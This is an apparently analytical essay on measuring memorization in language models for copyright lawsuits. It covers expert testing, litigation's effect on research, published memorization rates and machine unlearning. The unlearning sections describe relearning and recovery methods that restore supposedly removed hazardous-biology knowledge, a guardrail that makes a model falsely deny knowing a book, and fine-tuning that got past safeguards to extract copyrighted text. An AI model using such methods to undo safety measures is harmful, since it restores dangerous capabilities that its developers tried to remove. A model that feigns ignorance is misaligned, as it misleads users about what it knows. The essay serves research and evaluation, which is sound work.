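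An expert who uses ChatGPT to label outputs as copied could check its labels against a control. Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT labels 120 of 1,000 outputs as copied from the plaintiffs' books. It also labels 90 of 1,000 outputs from a similar model that was never trained on those books. Only the difference, about 30 outputs, would then be evidence of copying. The expert should also have people score a sample without seeing ChatGPT's labels, and should record the exact version of ChatGPT and every instruction given to it.

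ChatGPT has probably learned a good deal about well-known authors, so when it is used as the judge, it may also recognize a character's name and answer from what it has learned about the book instead of comparing the two passages. This resembles prompt leakage, except that the extra information comes from the judging model. An expert could check for it by changing the names in both passages and scoring them again.

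The decision should depend on whether the expert validated the AI's scores, which is unclear from the public accounts of the briefs. The defendants' broad argument that an expert can't rely on an AI's output goes too far. Chemists rely on instruments whose readings they could not produce by hand, and courts accept their evidence because someone has measured the instruments' errors. The plaintiffs' description of a low bar is also not quite right, since under Rule 702 they must show that the method is reliable.

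Recent problems with experts' use of AI in other cases may make the judge more cautious. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes a Medicare fraud suit in Utah in which an expert admitted at his deposition that ChatGPT had helped draft his report. The report contained misquotations and false citations, and the side that had hired him immediately asked to replace him. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* covered another expert who had used ChatGPT for his report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. Both experts used AI to help write their reports, whereas a tester who uses AI as a measuring instrument can check it against known cases.

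The Mosaic opinion is weakest on style. A model can imitate an author's style without having memorized any of her passages. When the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* pointed to evidence that Meta had trained Llama to imitate certain writers, Judge Chhabria answered that "style is not copyrightable—only expression is". Even a perfectly accurate score for style would do little to prove infringement. It might support an argument that imitations compete with the originals in the market, but the expert would need sales data to show that.

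### Methods that outsiders can't check

Outside researchers can rarely examine an expert's test as they would a published one. A party that hands over material in discovery can usually mark it as confidential, and an expert's report that quotes it then becomes confidential too. When a lawyer wants to file such a document, the judge has to decide which parts the public may see. In the Mosaic case, *Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Another Party's Material Should Be Filed* (2025) is a request for such a decision about a discovery letter and its exhibits.

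Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because training data and source code can be trade secrets, users' conversations are private, and a full list of prompts might teach others how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. But the redactions often go further. PPC Land reports that in the September 2026 briefs in the OpenAI case, they cover much of what each side considers its strongest material, including traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' internal comments.

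The opposing side's experts can normally read the confidential version, so qualified people do check the work. They have good reason to look for mistakes that hurt their client, but no reason to mention one that helps it. In *Kadrey*, neither side had much to gain from asking whether the 50-token limit came from the model or from the test. Meta benefited from the limit, and the plaintiffs had based most of their case on lost licensing fees. An independent researcher might well have asked, as Cooper did about the scores in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

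Secrecy also keeps experts from building on earlier cases. If a case settles, the expert reports may never become public, so experts in a later suit over the same model have to start again without knowing which prompts failed or how often the method gave false positives.

The *Kadrey* order cites the plaintiffs' expert by exhibit and paragraph number and gives her results in two sentences. Anyone can download Llama and could rerun her test if they knew which version of the model she used, how she chose the passages, how long the prompts were, and how many tokens she asked for. Disclosing these details would not reveal a trade secret.

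## Whether litigation distorts what researchers measure

Lawsuits keep some experts' work confidential, and they may also affect published research. Critics could argue that researchers' effort, access to data and publication decisions now favour the model properties that decide court cases over those that explain how models work. One can test this claim by splitting it into four parts and asking what each predicts.

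| Alleged bias | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Exact wording over paraphrase, style and facts | Tests for verbatim text crowd out other tests after the suits begin |
| Famous books over private or dangerous data | Work on personal records grows more slowly than similar research |
| Old models over current ones | Researchers keep testing the models named in lawsuits when better subjects are available |
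| Outputs over training choices | Researchers count copies but seldom test what causes them |

The popularity of memorization research doesn't prove that litigation distorts what researchers measure. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the first copyright suits over generative AI began at about the same time, so the growth in research since then could be due to the lawsuits or to the sudden importance of the models. Some topics do come directly from lawsuits. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper subtitled "A Study of the New York Times v. OpenAI 2023 Lawsuit". But a new topic harms a field only if it displaces better work or produces false results.

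### Exact wording, near-copies and facts

Researchers were counting exact matches before anyone sued over a language model, because exact matches are easy to count and hard to dispute. Copyright law pushes researchers away from exact matching, because near-copies and copied plots can also infringe. Haviv and colleagues complain that researchers answer copyright questions with tests designed for privacy and security. If they are right, the tests are not tailored enough to the courts' needs.

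Google, a defendant in some of the suits, was already counting near-copies of its models' training data in early 2024. Its first report on its open-weight Gemma models, *Gemma* (2024), treats a 50-token continuation as approximately memorized if it is within about five edits of the original. Roughly 50% more text met this standard than matched exactly. A year later, near-copies from Gemma 3 were about 24 times as common as exact ones, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). A test for exact matches would have missed nearly everything Gemma 3 had memorized, so researchers had good technical reasons to count near-copies, apart from any legal ones.

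Copyright doesn't protect facts or style, so litigants have less reason to pay for tests of either. Researchers still study how models learn facts, but often without calling it memorization. For example, Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on how models acquire factual knowledge during training. Haviv and colleagues cite theoretical papers from 2020 to 2025 proving that, for some problems, a model can't learn well without retaining information about its training examples. These theorems don't establish whether the retained information is a novel's wording or only its facts, so courts can do little with them, but theorists continued to prove them.

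### Famous books and private records

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that privacy researchers pay far too much attention to verbatim memorization. They collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and used GPT-4.1 to sort them by the kind of privacy incident they address. About 640 papers (48.4%) dealt with leaks of training data, while only about three (0.2%) dealt with AI tools that assemble scattered public information about a person.

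The count can't show that copyright suits caused this imbalance. The category of training data leaks is broad, covering membership inference, unlearning, and even the theft of whole models. Mireshghallah and Li credit its size to established research communities, such as the one around differential privacy, a way of training models that limits the influence of any one record. The foundational paper on using it in deep learning dates from 2016. The percentages also cover the whole decade, so they don't show what changed when the suits began. And because the sample contains only privacy papers, it would leave out the later work of a researcher who switched from patient records to novels.

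Mireshghallah herself co-wrote *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, on copyrighted books, the following year. This fits the claim, although one researcher's choice of project is not a trend. The history of extraction probability fits too. Hayes and colleagues, who introduced the measure, tested phone numbers only briefly and left other personal details to future work. Cooper and Lemley's team then applied the measure to 200 books. But a simpler explanation for that choice is that anyone can buy a novel and publish results about it, whereas a hospital can't hand out its patients' records.

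Work on private data has continued. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) presents early evidence that memorization could lead to diagnostic harm for people whose past records were used to train a model. The evidence comes from simulations based on real patients' records over time. Removing patients' names would not prevent this harm, and would make it harder to find out which patients the model affects.

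Lawsuits can also harm privacy in a way that extraction tests don't detect. Mireshghallah and Li point to the order in the *New York Times* case that made OpenAI keep conversations its users had deleted.

Verbatim tests would be the wrong tool for measuring dangerous knowledge, because a paraphrased recipe for a weapon is as harmful as a quotation. Developers use other tests. Google DeepMind gave Gemma 3 multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had pairs of people spend six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack, some with the model's help and some without. Someone who surveyed only memorization papers would miss both tests and could wrongly conclude that nobody was studying the problem.

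### The limit to older models

Court cases are biased toward older models. The suits against OpenAI cover seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The newest came out in July 2024. OpenAI's later work, including its reasoning models, is not at issue, according to a footnote. A lawsuit has to concern something the defendant has already done, and discovery takes years, so the best-documented models will usually be out of date by the time a judge rules.

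Researchers who aren't involved in litigation have their own reasons to test older models. They need the weights or the training data, and companies seldom release either for their best systems. It is also easier to find books for a negative control with an older model, because more books have come out since its training ended. When researchers choose recent models, they tend to choose ones with public training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tests OLMo 3 and two other open models, none of which is part of the OpenAI litigation.

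The gap is largest for current commercial chatbots. Nobody seems to have published a successor to the 2025 tests that tried to extract whole books from four production systems. This may be partly because the lawsuits focus on older products, but the cost of such tests and the companies' terms of use may also be reasons.

### The rates that developers publish

Google kept publishing how much its models memorize during the first year and a half after the *Times* sued OpenAI, even though facing copyright suits might give a company reason to stop.

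| Report | Memorization rate | Personal information in the memorized text |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma*, March 2024 | Similar to that of PaLM, an earlier Google model | Some, but none in the most sensitive category |
| *Gemma 2* (2024), August 2024 | Below 0.1% | 0.00026% of memorized data, none of it highly sensitive |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, March 2025 | Lower than for all earlier models compared | None found |
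| *Gemini 2.5* (2025), July 2025 | Much lower than for earlier models | None found |

Google also lists Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 among those that include a memorization rate. These reports don't show what developers disclose in late 2026. If newer reports omit the rate, the reason might be legal advice, competition or a decision to write shorter reports.

The published rates are hard to compare. Google first compared Gemma with PaLM using only text that both models had trained on, and Gemma seemed to memorize far less. But the two models shared little training data, and when Google estimated memorization across all of Gemma's training data, the rates were similar. The rates for Gemma 3 appear only in a chart with a logarithmic scale, which shows that they fell but makes it hard to tell by how much.

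Legal influence is easier to see in the wording of Google's Gemma reports than in their numbers. *Gemma* takes its definition of memorization from a glossary by GenLaw, a project of machine learning researchers and lawyers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* adds a footnote denying that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. The footnote protects Google's legal position but doesn't change any of the measurements. Eight months after the report, courts in Munich and London disagreed on whether a model holds such copies.

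### What causes memorization

Wei and colleagues observe that much of the machine learning research on copyright looks at models' outputs. They propose that courts should also judge how a developer trained its model. Under their "fair learning" standard, training is fair if it "does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data". To show how a court might apply this standard, they examined Pythia. Its developers trained it on the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets in which high-quality sources such as Wikipedia are repeated up to three times.

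The *Times* alleges that its own articles received extra weight in training, so the effect of such weighting matters in court. Comparing Wikipedia with ordinary web pages would not reveal it, because Wikipedia may be easier to predict for other reasons. But the Pile's creators had set aside some documents from each dataset at random and kept them out of training. As in a drug trial, chance alone decided which documents got the treatment. Wei and colleagues fitted the equation

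Mᵢ = α + βDᵢ + εᵢ

where Mᵢ is a memorization score for document *i*, Dᵢ is 1 if the model trained on the document and 0 if not, α is the average score without training, and εᵢ covers everything else. Because the split was random, β estimates the effect of training on the document.

The analysis covered up to 1,000 documents from each dataset and used four scores. One was whether the model reproduced 10 tokens exactly after a 40-token prompt. Ten tokens are too few to prove that a model memorized any one passage, but lucky guesses should be equally common for documents the model wasn't trained on, so they should cancel out in the comparison.

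The average effect was very small, with documents the model was trained on up to three times scoring almost the same as documents it was never trained on. But the model could have memorized a few documents heavily without changing the average much. The method also assumes that training on one document doesn't affect the score of another, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true. If the training set contained near-copies of a document that was left out, the measured effect would be too small.

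The result also doesn't mean repetition is harmless. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* reports how often two open models, Comma and DFM, reproduced the next 50 tokens of a training passage.

| Times the passage occurs in the training data | Comma | DFM | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 938 |
| 2–9 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 36 |
| 10 or more | 48.5% | 45.0% | 26 |

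A few repeats made little difference, but ten or more made a large one, consistent with the Pythia result and Carlini's 2022 study. The last row is based on only 26 prompts, and some of the most repeated text may be boilerplate that is easy to predict.

Wei and colleagues also estimated how well Pythia would predict a whole dataset if the developers had left it out of the Pile. They had no random split to use for this, and retraining the model without each dataset would have cost too much. So they counted how many similar snippets the Pile contains for each dataset and related that number to how well Pythia predicts the dataset. They predicted little change for most datasets, because similar text would remain in the others. The main exceptions were FreeLaw (legal texts) and PubMed Central (medical papers).

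Wei and colleagues stress that this second analysis shows only a correlation. A further weakness for copyright purposes is that the number of similar snippets correlated with most of their scores but not with verbatim memorization, which is what a novelist is most likely to sue over.

Under the proposal, a plaintiff would first show that the developer had copied her work. The developer, which has the data and the expertise, would then have to show that its training choices did not substantially add to memorization. Judges would decide what counts as substantial. They would also need a baseline, which the definition doesn't supply. Any training that leads a model to memorize a novel looks bad compared with leaving the novel out, but it might look good compared with other developers' training.

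Even without a court's approval, the proposal is an example of the law directing researchers toward causes. Litigation has had a similar effect on companies. Wei and colleagues report that in *Kadrey*, Meta ran ablations to justify its choice of data. These experiments remove part of the training data to measure its effect. In its brief, OpenAI says it has removed duplicates from its training data since GPT-2 and near-duplicates since GPT-3. It also describes training methods that discourage a model from learning the quirks of single examples. But OpenAI doesn't say how much each step reduced memorization.

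### Money and personal stakes

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) writes that active lawsuits have entangled research on AI and copyright with money over the past year or so, and that a growing share of the work comes from people with a personal stake in the cases. The field was "a bit of a backwater" when he began working in it in 2020. He still wants experts to take part, because courts need people who can explain the technology, but he considers disclosure of funding and possible conflicts of interest "a bare minimum requirement".

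Cooper also thinks many recent papers on copyright and AI rest on basic misconceptions. He considers many of these honest mistakes, but attributes others to extreme sloppiness or a wish for one side's argument to win. He says that correcting them takes up most of his time and that he is stepping back from new work in the area.

This is one well-informed participant's view, and he doesn't count the papers or name the people with a stake. His own decision is better evidence, though only of a small effect. If litigation drives away people who check other researchers' work, errors will last longer.

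Some researchers' ties to the two sides of the litigation are easy to find. Lemley, who often writes with Cooper, has represented AI companies. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a co-author of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, is an expert for the authors suing OpenAI. Employment can matter too. Christopher Choquette-Choo, Daphne Ippolito and Katherine Lee helped write leading studies of extraction and also contributed to Google's first Gemma report. Readers need to know about these ties, especially when they can't rerun the experiment, though none of them makes a result wrong.

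In the ethics statement of *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues write that litigants frequently cite such papers, sometimes for more than the evidence supports. They hope their work will help courts assess expert testimony, and they have released their code. Releasing code helps readers check the method, but authors should also disclose in a conflict statement who pays each of them, what role each has in any lawsuit, and whether a party saw the paper before publication.

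### What the lawsuits have added

Disputes over particular works led researchers to discover that models had memorized some books far more than averages suggested. Before testing individual books, Cooper and colleagues estimated the most memorization they might find. The Llama 3 models had memorized about ten times that much of some books. The team says it would not have believed that a model could generate a whole book if it had not seen these measurements first. The results add to knowledge of how models work, as well as providing evidence for a lawsuit.

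The better methods can also be useful outside lawsuits. Extraction probability started in privacy research, and the work on books added whole-document coverage and carefully matched controls. A hospital could use the same methods to test whether a model has memorized its patients' notes.

Lawsuits have also paid for tests and opened records on a scale academic researchers rarely manage. No laboratory had shared anything like the 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The authors' expert in the same litigation sent OpenAI's models more than 5.3 million prompts. Outside researchers still can't see the conversations, but they can now see the counts.

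The prospect of a lawsuit can also expose errors. Cooper had raised some of his concerns about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* privately in March 2026, before its release. He didn't want to criticize it publicly, and did so only when prospective plaintiffs took an interest. Reviewers might eventually have asked for the breakdown by match length that the paper now includes, but the risk of a lawsuit based on the coverage scores made it urgent.

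On balance, the lawsuits seem to have improved the measurement of copied text. They may still have drawn effort away from other questions.

### How to tell neglect from error

Researchers can neglect a question even when all their results are correct. If every study of memorization tested a bestseller and measured it perfectly, readers would conclude that models memorize large parts of most books, although Llama 3.1 70B memorized under 2% of most of the books that Cooper and colleagues tested. Better controls would not fix this, because each result would already be correct. Researchers would have to test obscure books as well.

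False results are a different problem from distortion by litigation. The disputed five-word coverage scores would need a proper control even without litigation. Lemley and Cooper concede that some published extraction work is invalid, but argue that the bad studies don't discredit the good ones. Even without a lawsuit, researchers have a reason to publish successful extractions and drop failed ones, because a failed extraction proves little.

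To show neglect, someone could compare the growth of two similar topics before and after the suits began. Suppose, as an invented example, that papers on extracting private records rose from 40 a year to 60, while papers on another privacy topic rose from 20 to 60. If the two topics had grown at the same rate before the suits, the slower growth afterward would suggest that something had held back the work on private records. Evidence that the same researchers had moved to studying copyrighted books would make lawsuits a likely cause.

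Researchers would need to choose the second topic carefully. Research on inferring personal details from text, for instance, changed after 2023 because language models became good at such inference. The 1,322 papers that Mireshghallah and Li reviewed would be a useful starting point if someone added the copyright papers and sorted them all by year.

To test for biased results, teams paid by plaintiffs, by defendants and by neither could measure the same passages in the same model, with the scoring rule fixed in advance. If the paid teams' results differed in the direction that helped their clients, money would be affecting the measurements. To test whether lawsuits reduce disclosure, researchers could compare companies that face copyright suits with companies that don't. If only the sued companies stopped publishing memorization rates, while still reporting their other safety tests, lawsuits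 would be the most likely reason.

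## Whether extraction tests can show that a model has unlearned something

If a judge decides that a model contains an infringing copy of a book, the court can order that copy destroyed as part of a final judgment. This power comes from Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Deletion Is Not Infringement* (2025). The *New York Times* asked for this remedy when it sued OpenAI. According to The Conversation's *Could a court really order the destruction of ChatGPT?*, the order would force OpenAI to delete models such as GPT-4 and their training data. The Atlantic notes that a company might then have to train a new model from scratch on licensed material.

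*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that private plaintiffs and public enforcers increasingly seek model deletion. But deleting a model because of one novel throws away everything it learned from millions of other documents, so a company would much rather remove the novel and keep the rest. The music publishers who sought an injunction against Anthropic asked for neither. They told the court that they did not want the company to retrain its models or remove data from existing ones, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. The judge refused the injunction in March 2025.

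In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich court went further and ordered the company to stop reproducing the song lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. A filter on ChatGPT's answers might satisfy the first requirement but would not satisfy the second, because the court had found that the models themselves contained the lyrics.

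Safety researchers want removal for a different reason. A developer may worry that its model contains enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a weapon, especially if the model is open-weight, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies or control how people use them. Both groups have turned to unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer contains particular data or knowledge, or no longer reveals it in its output. A court that orders a copy destroyed wants to know whether the model still contains it, but an extraction test measures only what the model outputs.

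### Retraining, altering and blocking

| Approach | What happens to the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | The developer trains a new set from the beginning | The cost, and copies of the data that the developer missed |
| Altering the weights | A short round of training or editing makes the unwanted output less likely | The data may still be there |
| Blocking outputs | Nothing | Anyone with the weights can run the model without the block |

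Researchers call retraining without the data the "gold standard" because data that a model was never trained on can't have affected its weights. Some methods give the same guarantee with less work by organizing the original training so that the developer needs to repeat only part of it. These methods work only if the developer planned for them before the original training.

A model that is blocked from giving information can look just like one that has forgotten it. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested guardrails that left the weights of a Llama 2 chat model unchanged. In an example from the paper, the model was prompted about the device that lets Hermione, a character in *Harry Potter*, travel in time, and it answered that it had never heard of such a thing.

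### What a failed extraction leaves open

If a tester extracts a long passage after unlearning, with proper controls, the passage is still in the weights. Failing to extract it doesn't show that it is gone because, as Cooper points out in his critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, some memorized text is not extractable.

In a hypothetical example, a developer tries to remove a novel from an open-weight model, and a tester then checks one 50-token passage and asks the model 20 questions about the plot.

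| Measurement | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction probability | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of the passage | 6 | about 30,000 |
| Average probability per correct token | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Plot questions answered correctly | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Sampling the model's output is now 4,000 times less likely to produce the passage. If every passage in the book changed this much, coverage at the usual 0.1% threshold would fall to zero, and the developer could truthfully report that a standard test found nothing.

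But the passage is still memorized. Its probability of 0.0001 is at least a trillion times that of comparable text the model has never seen, which is 10⁻¹⁶ or less. If the fall in probability is spread evenly over the passage, each correct token still has a probability of 0.83, so greedy decoding would return all 50 tokens on the first attempt.

The fall could also come from a single token. If unlearning made only the 25th token very unlikely and left the others unchanged, the model would nearly always go wrong there. Once the prompt included that token, the model would produce the remaining 25 about 63% of the time. A tester would notice this if she slid her window across the book instead of always starting at the same place.

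A model's ability to answer questions about the novel's plot matters less for copyright than for safety, although a summary as detailed as the one Judge Stein considered might infringe. If the novel were instead a manual on growing a dangerous virus, a model that could answer every question about it would be just as hazardous as before.

### "Who's Harry Potter?"

In the best-known attempt to make a model unlearn a book, two Microsoft researchers tried to make Meta's Llama 2 7B behave as if it had never trained on the *Harry Potter* novels (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023, *Who's Harry Potter?*). The obvious method, penalizing the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, also damages its understanding of ordinary language, because most correct predictions have nothing to do with *Harry Potter*. For example, if the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty also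 weakens the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is".

They needed to estimate what a model that had never seen the books would predict instead, and they combined two methods. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the novels. Tokens that became more likely in this "reinforced" copy were probably specific to the books, so they lowered the scores of those tokens:

generic score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score),

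where α controls the strength of the correction. Second, they had GPT-4 list names and expressions peculiar to the books and suggest neutral replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". This gave about 1,500 substitutions. They ran the original model on the altered text and recorded its predictions. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to make these generic predictions when it read the real text.

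The fine-tuning took about one hour of graphics-processor time, compared with 184,000 hours for the model's original training. The new model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". The probability that the next word after "Harry Potter studies" would be "magic" fell from 22% to zero. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, with the score on a test of common sense, for example, falling from 57.7% to 56.0%. Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they had effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall *Harry Potter* content, though they expected the technique to work less well on non-fiction and textbooks.

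Others soon disputed the claim. The subtitle of *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) is "Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model could produce *Harry Potter* facts "very easily" after seemingly successful unlearning. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) retested this method and three others on four of Meta's models, counting how often a query produced at least one correct reference to the books.

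These tests undermine the claim that the model could no longer recall the subject. They are weaker evidence that it still retained the novels' text, because fan sites, reviews and encyclopedias also name Harry's friends. A model that Meta had retrained without the seven books would presumably still have named those friends. The original experiment had no such model for comparison, so nobody could say how much the model should still know after a successful removal.

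### MUSE and the gap between text and knowledge

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built that comparison. They started with a 7-billion-weight model that had not trained on the *Harry Potter* books. They fine-tuned one copy on the books and a fan wiki, and another on the wiki alone. The second copy shows what a model looks like if it has never seen the books. The team then applied eight unlearning methods to the first copy and scored the results separately:

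- **Verbatim text.** The model continues a passage from the books, and a program scores how many words its answer shares, in order, with the original.
- **Knowledge.** The model answers questions about the books, and the program compares its answers with the correct ones.
- **Privacy.** A membership inference test, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data, tries to tell the books from unseen text. A score of zero means that it does no better than on the copy that never saw the books. A large negative score means that the books still look familiar to the model. A large positive score means that they look abnormally unfamiliar, which also gives them away.
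- **Usefulness.** The model answers questions about the wiki, which it was supposed to retain.

| Model | Verbatim text | Knowledge of the books | Privacy | Knowledge of the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the books | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| "Who's Harry Potter?" method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |
| Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
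| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | −25.0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues tested the "Who's Harry Potter?" method in a simplified form that adjusts the model's predictions as it writes and skips the final fine-tuning. As in the worked example, the verbatim score fell much more than the knowledge did. The method removed 96% of the excess verbatim score but only 12% of the excess knowledge, where excess is measured against the model that never saw the books. Because the method was simplified, these figures don't describe the model that Eldan and Russinovich released.

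The task vector method takes the change that extra training on the books would make to the model's weights and subtracts it. This lowered the knowledge score by seven points but barely changed the verbatim score, so a tester can't infer either score from the other.

Gradient ascent, the simple penalty that Eldan and Russinovich had rejected, scored zero on both, but it also scored zero on the wiki, which means it had ruined the model. The model that never saw the books scored 14.3 for verbatim text, because any two passages of English share some words in order. A successful removal should therefore bring the verbatim score down to about 14, and a score of zero suggests a problem.

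Later methods do better on some of these measures. *GROM* (2026) reports a privacy score of −3.8 on MUSE's set of news articles, where several of the 2024 methods had scored above 100 or below −95. *EvoMU* (2026) notes that results from the underlying membership test can vary a lot between random samples of data.

A good score also doesn't show where in the model the change happened. *GROM* alters only four late layers, where the model is close to choosing its next word. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared models before and after unlearning and found almost no change in the first two-thirds of their layers. It concludes that unlearning mostly redirects the output and leaves the knowledge largely intact. Similar activity in the early layers doesn't prove that every fact survived, but it is consistent with what happens when researchers train such models again.

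### When removed material comes back

A tester can briefly train an unlearned model on harmless text that doesn't contain the removed material. If the material returns, the new text can't have supplied it, so the weights must have retained at least part of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) ran this test and found that unlearned models tended to recover the removed content. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an earlier study by Hu and colleagues in which small amounts of loosely related data were enough to restore the removed content.

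The result is harder to interpret if the tester trains the model on the removed material itself, because a model that had never seen the material would also learn it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) addresses this by comparing how fast models learn the material. It used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors whom the model couldn't have learned about elsewhere. Models treated with three common unlearning methods regained the facts quickly. A newer method slowed the recovery but did not match a model retrained without the data.

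Recovery is not always complete. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses unlearning to imitate beginners, teaching the model again restored much of its original accuracy but not all of it, and the shortfall was larger when 30–50% of the material had been unlearned. Some of the knowledge may have been lost, or the unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to use it.

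*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered supposedly removed knowledge from models without further training or any other change to their weights. Its procedure recovered about twice as much as an existing one. Anyone who had used only the older procedure would have overestimated how much the models had forgotten.

The most recent figures come from *Representational Inertia* (2026), which tested three unlearning methods with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark. Random guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 65%, and after unlearning it scored 24%, 30% or 46%, depending on the method. With help from the original model's weights, all three unlearned versions scored about 60–64%.

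That recovery is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it looks, because the original weights could have reintroduced the knowledge. Without those weights, the model that had scored 30% reached 49%, and the one at 24% reached 39%. These gains do show retained knowledge, but they make up only part of the loss.

Most of these studies tested models for facts rather than long passages. For copied text, the closest evidence comes from fine-tuning that made commercial models reproduce long passages of copyrighted books. That fine-tuning got past safeguards, however, and nobody had claimed to have removed the books from the models.

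A court should therefore ask for more than a failed extraction before it accepts that a company has removed a book from a model. The company could show that the probability the model assigns to each passage has fallen to the level it assigns to passages from comparable books it never saw, and that it stays there after further training on other text. The company should also show that the model still works. Passing these tests would not prove that nothing of the book remains, but a model would be much less likely to pass them by accident.

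### Removed data and similar outputs

Retraining without a book avoids these doubts about the weights, but it doesn't establish what the new model can write. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by more than 30 computer scientists and lawyers, argues that developers can delete a file from a training set but can't delete everything the model might derive from the remaining files. A version of the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

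Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These pictures included people's own photographs, some taken at Disney theme parks, but no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. The model still draws a recognizable Mickey Mouse when asked for "Mickey Mouse", and a court might find the result substantially similar to Disney's character.

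A developer could go further and remove the holiday photographs, then other cartoon mice, then perhaps rodents in general. Each step makes an infringing picture less likely but also removes material that nobody had a right to object to. A filter that blocks pictures of Mickey must be able to recognize him, so the product as a whole still holds information about him even if the model doesn't.

Users can also put removed information back by pasting a deleted document into the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if nobody had removed it. A memorization tester should exclude the result as prompt leakage, but it matters to a safety team because users can get dangerous help this way.

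The same reasoning weakens an argument that a defendant might make in court. A company could retrain its model without the plaintiff's work, show that the new model still produces something similar, and say that the work was never the cause. Bogen and colleagues reply that the remaining data may include other copies or adaptations of the work. If the new model doesn't produce something similar, that isn't conclusive either, because training involves some randomness and two models trained on identical data can give different answers to the same prompt.

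The argument is strongest for characters, ideas and facts, which a model can learn from many sources, and weaker for long passages of prose. If a developer removed every copy of a novel, the new model would have a negligible chance of writing a particular page of it. In practice, finding every copy and quotation is difficult.

Bogen and colleagues want courts and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, rather than demand perfect results. Many of these researchers worked for Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from such a standard. The standard is still sensible for a model's outputs, since no filter catches everything. But it fits badly with an order to destroy a copy, because a company has either destroyed the copy or it hasn't.

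### From novels to dangerous knowledge

A verbatim test can't confirm that a model has lost dangerous knowledge, because such knowledge is seldom in one fixed passage. It may be scattered across hundreds of papers and textbooks. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, which no developer would want to remove entirely.

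But book tests have an advantage over safety tests because the tester knows exactly which text the model should no longer produce, can calculate its probability, and can use newer books as a negative control. To test for hazardous knowledge, she has to choose questions to represent a whole subject, and the model may answer them correctly without having that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They therefore set aside the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

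Books are a good first test of an unlearning method. If a novel's text comes back after brief training on something unrelated, the developer has good reason to doubt that the same method would remove knowledge of pathogens. Success with the novel would be much weaker evidence that the method would remove such knowledge, because MUSE showed that a model can stop reproducing a text and still know what it says. Invented material, such as the fictional author profiles in TOFU, is a useful second step because it tests whether the model has forgotten facts, and the source of those facts is still known.

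### Filtering before training

A developer can also leave the data out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

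The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder version of the biology test, in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the missing knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still resisted substantially. They report that others have consistently undone existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps.

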